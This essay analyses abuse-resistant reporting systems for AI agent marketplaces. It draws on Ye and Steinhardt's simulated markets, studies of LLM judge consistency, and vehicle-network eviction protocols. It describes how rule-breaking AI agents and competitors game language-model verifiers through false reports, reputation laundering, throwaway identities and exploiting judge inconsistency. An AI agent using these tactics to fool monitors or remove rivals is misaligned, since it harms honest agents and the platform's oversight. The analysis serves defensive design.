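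Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) used the detailed ratings to study the effects of the 2008 change. eBay published these ratings only as averages, so sellers couldn't tell what any one buyer had given them, and buyers could use them without much fear even before the change. Sellers with worse ratings than others tended to receive better ones afterwards, although they still trailed the rest. If the change had only made buyers more willing to criticise, ratings should have fallen. The improvement suggests that sellers treated buyers better once buyers could complain openly.

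A side that is protected from negative ratings can abuse its position. Bolton and colleagues heard from eBay traders about buyers who threatened sellers with bad feedback to get what they wanted. Their evidence was anecdotal, and they considered misconduct by sellers the larger problem. But a buyer who can't receive a negative rating risks little by making such a threat.

One-way rating would also be harder to apply to agents. Two agents may take turns hiring each other, so one that gets a bad rating for its work could retaliate the next time it is the customer. On a platform where agents post, trade and compete as equals, there may be no customer side to protect. Even where the roles are fixed, a rule about ratings would not stop the owner from filing a false report against the customer or attacking it somewhere else.

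### Hiding the reporter

If the accused doesn't know who filed a report, it can't easily punish the reporter. eBay's averages hid who gave each rating, but an average does this only when it covers enough buyers. If a seller with ten ratings of 5 makes one sale in a week and its average then falls to 4.6, it knows that the latest buyer gave it a 1.

It is hard to hide who filed a report, because a useful report describes what happened. If only one customer asked an agent to move files on Tuesday, a report that files disappeared that day identifies that customer even without a name. Removing such details protects the reporter but makes the report harder to check and harder for an innocent agent to rebut.

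Uncertainty about who filed a report may not deter retaliation much. Suppose the accused agent has narrowed the reporter down to five customers. If it can punish only one and picks at random, the reporter's risk of retaliation is a fifth of what it would be if the agent were sure. But if a revenge rating costs a fraction of a cent, the agent can rate all five badly. The reporter is then no safer than if the agent had known who filed the report, and four customers who said nothing suffer too. Five bad ratings would at least be easier for the platform to notice than one.

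Anonymity protects both honest and false reporters from retaliation by the accused. It also conceals their motives. An agent that knows its accuser may be able to show that the accuser is a direct competitor or never hired it. A competitor's report can still be true, but a verifier would want to know about the connection before deciding how closely to examine the report.

A platform can avoid part of this problem by knowing who the reporter is but not telling the accused. It can then check whether the reporter is a competitor, notice repeated false reports, and penalise the reporter without revealing its name. But honest reporters have to trust the platform to keep their names secret, and they may hesitate if it is small, poorly secured, or run by a company with its own agents on the market.

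Public ledgers such as ERC-8004 permanently record the address behind every rating. This helps investigators, and Xiong and colleagues could trace groups of raters to a common funder only because the records were public. But an agent that receives a bad rating can also look up the rater's address and, if it belongs to another agent's owner, give that owner's agent a bad rating in return. Withdrawing the original rating wouldn't hide who submitted it.

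A customer could avoid retaliation by rating from a new wallet, but filters meant to catch Sybil identities discount ratings from wallets with no history, and marketplaces that count only known customers would ignore the rating. The ratings that carry the most weight on a public ledger therefore come from the addresses that are easiest to retaliate against. Competitors face less risk, because they can buy a cheap service from each new wallet and discard the wallet after posting a rating.

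## Checking reports and weighting reporters by their record

A platform that hides reporters' names from the accused but keeps them on file can track how often each reporter is right. Ye and Steinhardt designed four rules to replace one that removes an agent after any report, and two of the four use such records. All four remove an accused agent only after a verifier has confirmed a report against it.

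### From checking reports to scoring reporters

The simplest replacement, called Checked, sends every report to a language model. The model scores the accused agent's recent actions 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 for an uncertain case or 0 for no violation, and the platform removes the agent only if the score is 1. Ye and Steinhardt chose a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, because a large one would cost too much on a busy platform. The model received the agent's actions but not the agent's private reasoning, which a real platform often couldn't see.

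The Checked rule requires more verification as the number of reports grows, and it lets a reporter whose accusation fails file it again in the next round without penalty. A rule called Backfire deals with repeat filing by removing the reporter whenever the verifier rejects a report. Since only a score of 1 makes a report valid, a reporter could apparently be removed even when the verifier was just unsure.

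RepVote takes away a false reporter's influence instead of removing it. Each agent has a reliability of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that the verifier has found valid and f is the number found invalid. The constants treat a newcomer as if it had already filed two valid reports and one invalid one, so it starts at 2/3. When an agent reports a target, the platform adds the reporter's reliability to the target's suspicion score. Once that score reaches 2/3, the verifier checks the target. The platform then updates the reliability of everyone who contributed and resets the score to zero. A single report from a newcomer is therefore just enough to trigger a check.

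EscRepVote works in the same way but makes each false report cost more than the one before:

(2 + v)/(3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Under EscRepVote with k = 3, the value in the main experiments, the first invalid report adds 3 to the denominator, the second 6 and the third 9. An agent with five invalid reports and no valid ones has a reliability of 2/8 = 0.25 under RepVote and 2/48, or about 0.04, under EscRepVote. It would have to report the same target three times to trigger a check under RepVote, and 16 times under EscRepVote.

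A high reliability doesn't get anyone convicted. It only determines how soon the verifier looks at the target, so these two rules protect compliant agents by giving the verifier fewer chances to make a mistake about them. Suppose the verifier wrongly convicts a compliant agent in 2% of checks, each independent of the others, and one new agent falsely reports the same rival in each of 15 rounds. If nobody else reports the rival and each failed check counts once against the reporter, the formulas give these results:

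| Rule | Checks the reporter can force | Chance that the rival is wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 15 | 26% |
| RepVote | 6 | 11% |
| EscRepVote | 4 | 8% |
| Backfire | 1 | 2% |

Suspicion scores don't fade with time, so even a reporter with a terrible record can eventually force another check. Under EscRepVote, a reporter with four failed checks would need 11 more reports to force a fifth. A 15-round simulation would end before that happened, but on a platform that allowed one report a day, it would take less than two weeks.

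### Mixing true reports with false ones

A dishonest reporter can try to keep its influence by also filing true reports, a tactic Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. The table shows an agent that files two valid reports for every invalid one. It includes a version that counts each invalid report three times as a fixed penalty.

| Valid and invalid reports | RepVote | Fixed penalty | EscRepVote |
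|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 and 10 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 200 and 100 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

Under RepVote, an agent's reliability settles at the share of its reports that are valid, so an agent that lies one time in three never falls below a newcomer's score. With a fixed penalty for invalid reports, reliability still settles, but at a lower level. Under EscRepVote, the penalty grows roughly with the square of the number of invalid reports, while the credit for valid ones grows only in proportion to their number. An agent that keeps lying one time in three therefore sees its reliability fall towards zero.

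Ye and Steinhardt also worked out how many true reports an agent needs to stay at or above 2/3. RepVote requires at least two true reports for each false one, while EscRepVote requires at least 3f(f + 1) true reports for f false ones. An agent that files 300 reports, with the true ones first, can include 100 false ones under RepVote but only nine under EscRepVote.

The same formula applies to honest reporters who make mistakes. Suppose the verifier rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports. Under EscRepVote, the agent's reliability falls below 2/3 with its sixth rejected report, after about 120 reports, and is about 0.20 after 1,000. Ye and Steinhardt present the decline to zero as a way of closing the loophole for launderers, but their proof covers any reporter with a constant error rate. A platform that ran for years would gradually stop giving weight to its most active honest reporters.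 The platform could let old mistakes expire, but that would also help patient liars.

### Results in the three simulated markets

Ye and Steinhardt tested the rules in the marketing, chatbot and fishery settings, using the same four kinds of bad agent that had abused the rule of removing an agent after any report. The scores below use the same measure as before, where 1 is no better than random removal and higher is better. The best score in each row is in bold.

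| Setting and bad agents | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing, told to win at all costs | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, given a hint about abuse | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing, told to file reports | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
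| Chatbots, told to win at all costs | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, given a hint about abuse | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to file reports | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win at all costs | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishery, given a hint about abuse | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
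| Fishery, told to file reports | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Even a very small verifier helped. Checked did better than removal on any report in 11 of the 12 cases and tied with it in the other, where both scored 0.92. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 cases and never scored below 1.77. Backfire came first more often than any other rule, including in all three cases where the bad agents had explicit instructions to abuse reporting. But it also had the worst score in the table, 0.72 for fine-tuned chatbots, which is worse than removing agents at random.

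An operator who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect therefore has good reason to prefer EscRepVote, as Ye and Steinhardt recommend. Some of the rankings are close, though. With chatbots told to win at all costs, EscRepVote came second with 3.93, against 3.87 for Backfire. When Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote to study different values of k, using four random seeds instead of eight, its score with the same k fell to 3.13 in that case and rose from 2.76 to 3.40 in the marketing setting with fine-tuned agents. The general pattern is more convincing than any one ranking. The same is true of the choice of k = 3, which did best in six of the nine cases they tried.

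The score also doesn't reflect how many rule-breakers a rule catches in total. Suppose one rule removes 10% of rule-breakers and 2% of compliant agents, and another removes 50% and 10%. If each removes both kinds at a steady rate, both score 5, although the second catches five times as many rule-breakers. In the earlier marketplace of 950 compliant agents and 50 rule-breakers, the second rule would still remove 95 compliant agents and only 25 rule-breakers.

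Weighting reporters was also supposed to save money by keeping unreliable reports away from the verifier. EscRepVote used less of the verifier's time than Checked in eight of the 12 cases, with a low of 63% of Checked's time. But it used 71% more in the marketing setting when bad agents had instructions to file reports. The simple average of the 12 ratios is 0.99, so EscRepVote was more accurate while using about the same amount of the verifier's time on average. Backfire's use of the verifier varied even more, from 14% to 197% of Checked's. One likely reason for the higher use is that removing fewer agents leaves more of them to file reports.

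### How Backfire treats honest mistakes

Backfire works well when bad agents lie constantly, because it removes any agent whose report the verifier rejects. When they lie less often, it catches fewer of them but still removes good agents whenever they or the verifier make a mistake. For example, if a good agent files one report per round and the verifier rejects 5% of its reports, it has a 54% chance of removal within 15 rounds. An equally good agent that never reports anyone faces no such risk, so Backfire tends to remove the agents that help with enforcement.

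In the marketing setting with agents told to win at all costs, Backfire had removed about as many bad agents as EscRepVote by the end, but roughly twice as many good ones. Under EscRepVote, an honest mistake reduces the reporter's influence, but only a confirmed report from someone else can remove the reporter.

Some human platforms have managed without penalizing users for mistaken reports. On the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers, staff checked abuse reports, usually within a day, and mistaken ones carried no penalty. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that users who filed more reports also had more of them upheld, and concluded that people generally weren't abusing the system. That correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it would have been perfect even if staff had rejected exactly half of every user's reports. Most people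 on the site also had little to gain from removing someone's answer, unlike an agent competing for customers.

### What a new identity buys

Ye and Steinhardt's simulations admitted no newcomers, so the effect of fake identities has to be worked out from the formulas. A newcomer starts at 2/3, exactly the level that triggers a check. An attacker can therefore use each new identity to trigger one check of a chosen rival under either RepVote or EscRepVote. Backfire is no better, because an attacker who planned to discard an account after one report doesn't mind losing it.

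If the verifier wrongly convicts a compliant agent 2% of the time and each check is independent, an attacker who uses 50 new identities to trigger 50 checks has about a 64% chance of getting the agent removed (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>). Escalating penalties don't prevent this, because each identity has to lie only once. The attacker could also reuse the identities. After one failed report, an identity has a reliability of 1/3 under EscRepVote, so two of them reporting together can trigger another check. The 50 used identities could therefore force 25 more checks.

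The earlier competitor with $1 throwaway accounts needed only about a 1% chance of success to make each false report profitable, so a 2% chance is also enough.

Lying through new identities also takes fewer accounts than laundering, in which an attacker builds up a record by having one of its accounts break a rule and another report it. Under EscRepVote, an attacker would have to sacrifice 18 accounts this way to file two false reports and still have a reliability of 2/3, whereas two new accounts would be enough to file the false reports.

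A platform could raise the threshold for a check from 2/3 to 0.8. A newcomer would then need either two valid reports on its record or someone else to report the same target. An attacker would need twice as many identities for each check, but a customer robbed by an agent on their first purchase could no longer get the agent checked unless someone else reported it too.

It is hard to say how realistic the 2% figure is because Ye and Steinhardt don't report how often the small verifier convicted compliant agents. They do report that over a whole run GPT-5 mini, the study's own judge, flagged 3% of the marketing agents, 6% of the fishers and 18% of the chatbots that a stronger judge considered innocent. GPT-5 mini checked each agent up to 15 times, so its error rate per check must have been lower.

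### Are repeated checks independent?

The 64% figure assumes that the verifier makes a fresh decision each time. If it always gives the same answer to the same evidence, 50 checks are no riskier than one. Real models fall somewhere in between. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare the same pairs of answers ten times, on settings meant to make their output repeatable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped 4.9% of the time on one set of questions. The flips came from a minority of close cases, where verdicts flipped about 40% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13% of its verdicts on the same questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10%.

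If verifiers of rule-breaking behave similarly, repeated checks would be harmless to most compliant agents and very dangerous to a few. Suppose 5% of compliant agents are borderline cases that the verifier convicts 40% of the time, and it never convicts the rest. The average error rate is still 2%, but 50 checks of a randomly chosen compliant agent would convict it at least once about 5% of the time, compared with 64% if every check had an independent 2% chance of error. A borderline agent would have an 87% chance of removal after four checks. A competitor with many rivals could report each of them a few times to find the vulnerable ones.

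The evidence also changes, because an agent that keeps working gives the verifier new actions to misjudge, and the attacker can write a different accusation each time. Over several months, the result could come closer to the independent calculation.

Running the verifier several times and taking the majority verdict would reduce the effect of chance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of whether models repeat their own verdicts, found that the majority needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. If a single run convicts an agent 40% of the time, a majority of 11 would convict it about 25% of the time. An attacker who filed four separate reports would still have a 68% chance of at least one conviction.

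If the evidence hasn't changed, the platform would do better to add up the votes from all four checks. The chance that most of the 44 votes would go against the agent is only about 7%. Repeated checks are dangerous mainly because one conviction overrides any number of acquittals.

A verifier can be consistent without being accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 14 models as judges. Qwen 3 8B gave the most consistent verdicts when it repeated the same task, but on one of the two tests it changed 37% of its verdicts when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. An attacker who found a similar weakness in a platform's verifier could keep exploiting it, and taking the majority verdict from several runs wouldn't help.

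### Remembering verdicts and limiting checks

A platform could instead cache its verdicts, storing the result of each check and reusing it when someone reports the same actions again. Fifty identities reporting one advertisement would then lead to only one decision. The cache has to cover all the rules, or an attacker could accuse the advertisement of breaking each rule in turn. The marketing agents had nine rules, and nine independent checks with a 2% error rate would give a 17% chance of a wrongful removal.

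Caching protects only an agent's past conduct, so an attacker can still report each new advertisement from an agent that publishes one every day. A rule-breaking agent could also exploit the cache by having an accomplice file a deliberately weak report, in the hope that the verifier clears the agent. A later reporter with better evidence would get the old verdict. The platform should therefore reopen a case when a report adds new facts, but not when it only adds new wording.

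The system could also limit how often the verifier checks the same agent. At one check a week, an attacker would need almost a year to force 50 checks, but the chance of a wrongful removal by then would still be 64% if the checks were independent. A strict limit would also help a rule-breaking agent whose accomplices used up the week's check just before it cheated someone. A safer version would limit only checks prompted by reporters with no record, and make exceptions for reports with strong evidence.

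Ye and Steinhardt suggest, but haven't tested, a different way to limit attackers' choice of target. Once per cycle of a few rounds, each agent would have to review another agent chosen at random. If an attacker controlled 50 of 1,000 identities, one of them would be assigned to a particular rival only about once every 20 cycles. But a platform would still need voluntary reports from victims, who can't wait for a random assignment.

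### Asking more verifiers

Ye and Steinhardt also suggest combining several verifiers, or using a cheap one to decide which cases go to an expensive one. If a second verifier also had a 2% error rate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, both would wrongly convict the same agent in 0.04% of checks. Over 50 checks, the chance of a wrongful removal would be about 2%. If the second verifier repeated half of the first one's mistakes, the joint error rate would be 1%, and the chance of a wrongful removal over 50 checks would be 39%.

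Language models seem to share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is approximately

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

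Even requiring all nine judges to agree would leave many errors. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and wrong on about 29 of those. Many of the questions also divided the human annotators, so the models might share fewer mistakes about obvious violations, but a platform needs a panel least in those cases.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem with ten judges, whose votes were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. An operator should therefore choose verifiers from different developers, but shouldn't multiply their error rates as if the errors were independent.

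### Checking only some reports

If checking every report is impractical, a platform can check a random sample and act on the rest according to each reporter's record. Sandler and Muthukrishnan (2010), in *Monitoring Algorithms for Negative Feedback Systems*, designed such a method at Google. In its simplest form, the platform always checks a new reporter's first report, then checks that reporter less often as long as it finds no false reports. It accepts any report it doesn't check.

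Suppose the platform is willing to accept false reports unchecked up to 10% of the time. After 100 reports with no false one found, it checks the next with a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. If that check finds a false report, the platform estimates that it has missed about ten others, because it was checking only one report in 11. It then raises the probability of a check to 91%. Sandler and Muthukrishnan proved that the expected share of missed false reports stays within the chosen limit, even if the reporter adapts its strategy to what the platform does.

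Sandler and Muthukrishnan also tried a fuller version, which can reject as well as accept reports without checking them, on about 230,000 reports to Google services. It needed to check only about one in three. But the data came from some 650 people who had each filed at least 50 reports. They left people with only a few reports to future work, noting that such people can account for a significant share of all reports. The method saves no checks on identities that each report once, because it checks every first report.

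A low average error rate also does little to protect an agent that a reporter singles out. After 1,000 true reports, a reporter would have only about one report in 100 checked. It could then expect to get roughly 100 false reports accepted before the platform caught one, and it could aim them all at its rivals. A platform for agents would be safer if it used random sampling only to decide which reports to ignore, and never restricted an agent without a check. It would miss some true reports, but a reporter with a long honest record couldn't get a competitor removed unchecked.

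### Working out who is reliable without checking

When many people rate the same things, a platform can estimate how reliable each rater is by comparing their ratings. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) shows how to do this with comments on a website. In its model, each comment is either good or abusive, and each rater judges comments correctly with some fixed but unknown probability. The method looks for the pattern of good and abusive comments that best explains all the ratings together, using the main eigenvector of a matrix that shows how similarly people rated each pair of comments.

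If two camps of raters always disagree, the ratings alone can't show which camp is honest. Ghosh and colleagues therefore assume that the platform knows one rater who is right more than half the time, though it doesn't need to know how accurate that rater is. The platform compares the pattern with the trusted rater's judgements and reverses it if the two mostly disagree. Cheng and Friedman's proof about fake identities points to a similar need, since a formula that treats everyone alike can't distinguish an honest group from a copy of it made of fake identities.

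The accuracy of the method depends on the raters' competence, defined as (2ψ − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where ψ is the probability that a rater is right. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a competence of 0.64, and so does someone who is wrong 90% of the time, because the platform can reverse a consistent liar's ratings. Random ratings have a competence of zero and do more damage than consistent lies. With n raters, T comments and an average competence of κ, the corrected version of the paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − η, the share of comments misjudged is at most

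6√(log n × log(4/η)/(cκn)) + 2/(κT)

where c is a constant that the paper doesn't specify. The formula applies once there are enough raters and comments, and the limit shrinks as their numbers grow. In simulations with 100 raters and 1,000 comments, errors fell to a few per cent even when average competence was fairly low.

Raters who coordinate their lies are a bigger problem. If b of them join n honest raters, the limit rises by 6b/(κn), where κ is now the honest raters' average competence. With 1,000 honest raters who are each right 80% of the time, κ is 0.36, so ten colluders raise the limit by 17 percentage points. Sixty raise it by 100 points, and the proof then guarantees nothing. The method might still work in practice, but the guarantee covers only a small minority of fake identities. On the BSC blockchain, one funder financed 20 of the 76 wallets that rated agents. The guarantee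 would offer no protection against those 20 even if the other 56 raters were perfect.

Ghosh and colleagues also consider raters who judge everything honestly until the one comment they care about, as a competitor with a single rival would. In a second version of their method, each vote has a weight of ½ log(ψ/(1 − ψ)), where ψ is the rater's accuracy, so a rater with a record of 99% accuracy counts for 3.3 times as much as one with 80%. A rater who lies after earning a 99% record could therefore outvote three honest raters with 80% records. They prove that the risk of a wrong result stays very small if such liars are few compared with the honest raters. That condition is plausible for a popular video but less so for an agent with six customers.

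Methods of this kind can also silence accurate raters. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Stewart, 2025) simulates Community Notes, a fact-checking system that also learns from raters' past ratings. The simulated system suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes and was very sensitive to raters who favoured their own group.

These methods have much less data to compare when they are applied to reports instead of ratings. Sandler and Muthukrishnan found that flagged items seldom received more than one report, so there was usually no second report to compare with the first. A marketplace could compare ratings of service where agents have many customers in common, but it would still need to check a single customer's accusation of theft.

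## Making accusers bear a cost

Weighting reporters by their records does little against someone who uses each identity once, because a new identity has no record to lose. Requiring a stake means that even a new identity has something to lose, since the reporter puts up money before filing and forfeits it if the verifier rejects the report. Suppose each stake is $30 and the verifier accepts 2% of false reports, with each check independent. An attacker who files false reports against a rival until one is accepted will lose 49 stakes on average, or $1,470, even with a new identity every time.

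### Choosing the size of the stake

A stake has to be large enough to deter attackers and small enough for honest reporters to accept. Let S be the stake, R the reward for a report that the verifier upholds, and a the chance that it upholds an honest reporter's claim. Honest reporters gain on average, or at least break even, when

aR ≥ (1 − a)S

An attacker who would gain G from a successful false report, and succeeds with probability q, loses on average when

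(1 − q)S > qG

This is the earlier condition for competitive false reporting, with the stake as the penalty and no other filing cost. Together, the two conditions require

qG/(1 − q) < S ≤ aR/(1 − a)

Suppose the verifier upholds 80% of honest reports and 10% of false ones, and pays $10 for each honest report it upholds. Honest reporters will accept a stake of up to 0.8 × 10/0.2 = $40. Deterring an attacker who would gain $200 requires a stake above 0.1 × 200/0.9 = $22.22, so any stake between about $22 and $40 works. If the attacker would gain $500, the stake has to be above $55.56, which is more than honest reporters will accept, so no stake works.

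Stakes make a good verifier more effective, but they can't compensate for one that is easily fooled. A suitable stake exists only if G/R is less than a/(1 − a) multiplied by (1 − q)/q. In the example, that product is 4 × 9 = 36, so with a $10 reward, stakes can deter attackers who would gain up to $360. If the verifier let through only 2% of false reports, the limit would rise to $1,960. If skilled argument fooled it 34.7% of the time, as outside comments fooled the decision model Jev, the limit would fall to about $75.

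Raising the reward also makes honest reporters willing to risk a larger stake. With a $20 reward, they would accept a stake of up to $80, which is enough to deter the attacker with $500 to gain. But if it costs $1 to register an agent, someone could register one, have it break a rule, report it, and make $19. To prevent this, the reward has to stay below the cost of a disposable agent, which is close to zero on an open registry. Honest reporters would then need some other reason to risk a stake, such as getting a refund from the agent that cheated them.

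The calculation also assumes that a failed report gains the attacker nothing. If the platform hides the reported agent while checking the report, the attacker benefits from the delay even if the platform rejects the report. If that delay is worth $30, the stake must exceed (0.1 × 200 + 30)/0.9 = $55.56 to deter the attacker with $200 to gain, which is again too much for honest reporters.

### Who stops reporting

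A reporter who stakes S for a reward of R breaks even when the chance of success is S/(R + S). The table shows how sure an honest reporter has to be that a report is true when the reward is $10 and the verifier accepts 10% of false reports.

| Attacker's gain | Stake needed to deter it | Chance of success an honest reporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5.56 | 36% |
| $200 | $22.22 | 69% |
| $500 | $55.56 | 85% |
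| $2,000 | $222.22 | 96% |

A customer with logs of an agent copying private files might be 96% sure of winning. Someone who thinks an advertisement is misleading can rarely be that confident, even if the advertisement does more harm. The more valuable an agent's business is to its rivals, the larger the stake must be to deter false reports from them. As the stake grows, people will report fewer doubtful cases.

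*Local Voting Games for Misbehavior Detection in VANETs in Presence of Uncertainty* (2019) models a similar choice for cars that vote on whether another car is malicious. A car abstains if it hasn't monitored the target, or if voting has a lower payoff than abstaining. If too few cars vote, the case stays undecided. Abstaining is useful when voters are uninformed, but a large stake would also silence several independent witnesses who are each 70% sure, even though their combined evidence could be strong.

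Stakes also favour people with money. A customer with $50 may not want to risk $40 on an honest report that has a one-in-five chance of rejection. A company that filed 100 reports with the same chance of rejection, staking $30 on each, would expect to earn $800 in rewards and lose $600 in stakes, for a gain of $200. Wealthy attackers have the same advantage, since they can afford to lose several stakes in a row and often have more business to gain.

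A platform could reduce both problems by taking the stake only when it finds a report false, and returning it when the evidence is insufficient. Suppose the verifier upholds 80% of honest reports, finds 18% unproven and wrongly judges 2% to be false. Honest reporters who gain $10 from an upheld report could then accept a stake of up to 0.8 × 10/0.02 = $400. Suppose the verifier also upholds 10% of an attacker's reports and finds half of the rest false. A stake above 50/0.45 = $111 would then deter the attacker with $500 to gain. The attacker would respond by making vaguer accusations, which are harder to disprove.

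### Cars that vote against their neighbours

Researchers on vehicle networks, in which cars warn one another of ice, traffic jams and accidents by short-range radio, have worked on a version of this problem for two decades. Digital signatures keep outsiders from joining, but an attacker with valid keys can still send false warnings, as van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues (2016) note in *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems*. A central authority can revoke those keys, but cars may be unable to reach it. Two cars passing in opposite directions at 100 km/h, with a radio range of 300 metres, are in contact for only about 11 seconds, so nearby cars have to decide for themselves which senders to ignore.

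*Eviction of Misbehaving and Faulty Nodes in Vehicular Networks* (Raya, Papadimitratos and colleagues, 2007) proposes a voting protocol called LEAVE. When a car detects false data, it broadcasts an accusation against the sender. Other cars add up the accusations they receive, giving less weight to those from cars that have been accused themselves. Once the total passes a threshold, they ignore the suspect and tell their neighbours to do the same. In simulations of reasonably dense city traffic, 80% to 90% of cars were set to ignore an attacker before they received its first message.

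In LEAVE, a car loses almost nothing by accusing another, so neither honest nor dishonest cars have much reason to hold back. The protocol assumes that most of the cars near a suspect are honest. A few attackers driving together can outnumber the honest cars around them, even if most cars in the city are honest. *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* (2020) adds that when cars use changing pseudonyms to protect their privacy, one attacker can use several at once and create a majority alone. A reporting system for AI agents has the same weakness if identities are free, and the attackers don't need to be in the same place.

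Raya and colleagues limited the damage by making eviction local and temporary. An eviction lasts only while the cars are in contact. Cars can't revoke another car's keys, even as a group, but they can send evidence to the authority, which decides whether to revoke them. On an agent marketplace, this would be like letting customers block an agent for themselves and warn others nearby, but not remove it from the registry.

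### Removing the accuser as well

The most extreme way to penalize accusers is to remove them along with the accused. Clulow and Moore's *Suicide for the Common Good* (2006) proposed this for networks without a central authority. A device that sees another misbehave broadcasts a signed message naming both of them. The others check the signature and permanently ignore both devices. One honest witness is enough to remove a misbehaving device, so there is no vote to rig, and an attacker loses one of its own devices with each false accusation.

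This is harsher than Backfire because it removes truthful accusers too. Backfire removes the accuser only if the verifier rejects the report. In the earlier marketplace of 950 compliant agents and 50 rule-breakers, removing every rule-breaker would also remove 50 compliant agents, even if nobody lied or made a mistake.

According to Clulow and Moore, the exchange is worthwhile only if an attacker values keeping a device inside the network more than removing one honest device. The devices must also be of similar value, so that a tiny sensor can't eliminate a base station, and honest devices must put the network's interests above their own. That last condition is plausible for sensors that all belong to one army, which Clulow and Moore contrast with file-sharing networks, where each user controls a device. They add that the method makes no sense when anyone can verify the evidence, because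 the accuser then doesn't need to prove its sincerity.

Most agent marketplaces would not meet these conditions. An attacker could sacrifice a $1 account to remove a rival with thousands of customers, while an honest agent would have to give up its own business to warn strangers. Clulow and Moore assume that some other mechanism prevents Sybil attacks. They also suggest requiring several devices to sacrifice themselves for each one removed, which would make the losses on each side more equal but honest reports even rarer.

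### A temporary sacrifice

Two years later, Moore, Raya and colleagues (2008) adapted the idea for cars in *Fast exclusion of errant devices from vehicular networks*. In their version, Stinger, neighbours temporarily ignore both the accuser and the accused, but both can still receive safety messages. They compared it with LEAVE in simulations of 150 cars in a small city area.

| Greatest distance at which cars could detect a bad car | Time exposed to it under LEAVE | Time exposed to it under Stinger |
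|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 2.9 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 200 metres | 11.4 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| 100 metres | 25.8 seconds | 8.6 seconds |

Stinger was faster because nobody had to wait for votes, but it handled honest mistakes worse. When each car had a 5% chance per minute of wrongly detecting misbehaviour, cars under Stinger ended up ignoring 12% of their honest neighbours. LEAVE had no trouble even at 10%, as long as different cars didn't make the same mistake.

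The researchers then gave attackers control of 10% of the cars. When these cars only spread false warnings, Stinger led honest cars to ignore 2.8% of their honest neighbours. When they also accused every honest car they met, the figure rose to 21.2%. The protocol does limit the damage, because a car that has acted on one accusation ignores that accuser from then on. Each attacker can therefore make a given car ignore only one honest neighbour.

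Uncoordinated false votes had no effect in LEAVE, but a group larger than the voting threshold could eject any honest car it met. Moore and colleagues didn't simulate the second case because they considered the outcome obvious. A vote is therefore safer against liars acting alone, while an accusation that penalises the accuser is safer against an organised group, provided its members can't easily replace their identities.

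Moore and colleagues suggest combining voting with Stinger. Cars would vote when there was time and use Stinger in an emergency, and neighbours would start listening to the accuser again if enough other cars confirmed the accusation. The accuser's standing would then work like a stake, returned if the accuser was right. They left testing it to future work.

Reidt and colleagues extended Clulow and Moore's scheme by rewarding devices that sacrifice themselves and readmitting them to the network. *Data-centric Misbehavior Detection in VANETs* (2011) describes this extension and asks who would set the costs and benefits and how they would change over time. Whoever runs a marketplace would have to answer the same questions. Readmitting only truthful accusers would also require a verifier to decide which accusers had told the truth.

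### Leaving the cost to someone else

When reporting is costly and everyone benefits from a removal, each witness would prefer that someone else report. *Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks* (Raya, Manshaei and colleagues, 2008) analyzes what selfish cars would do. Each car can abstain at no cost, vote at a small cost, or sacrifice its current identity at a cost of one unit. The cars decide in turn and can see earlier decisions.

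Suppose three cars have detected an attacker, and removing it takes either two votes or one car sacrificing itself. A car loses 0.02 units by voting, and each car loses 0.5 if the attacker stays. The first car abstains because the other two can still supply both votes. The second has to vote because the third's vote alone wouldn't be enough, and the third votes too. If each car would instead lose more than one unit by leaving the attacker in place, the first two abstain and the third sacrifices itself.

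This works in theory but failed completely in the simulation. The cars that everyone was relying on drove out of range before their turn, so the network removed no attackers. When the researchers assumed instead that the damage grew with every delay, cars had a reason to act early. *Optimal Revocations in Ephemeral Networks*, by Bilogrevic, Manshaei and colleagues, adds rewards for taking part and shows that these can guarantee that cars remove malicious devices, even ones that collude. Without such incentives, customers might each wait for someone else to risk a stake against a dishonest agent, then stop using the marketplace before anyone does.

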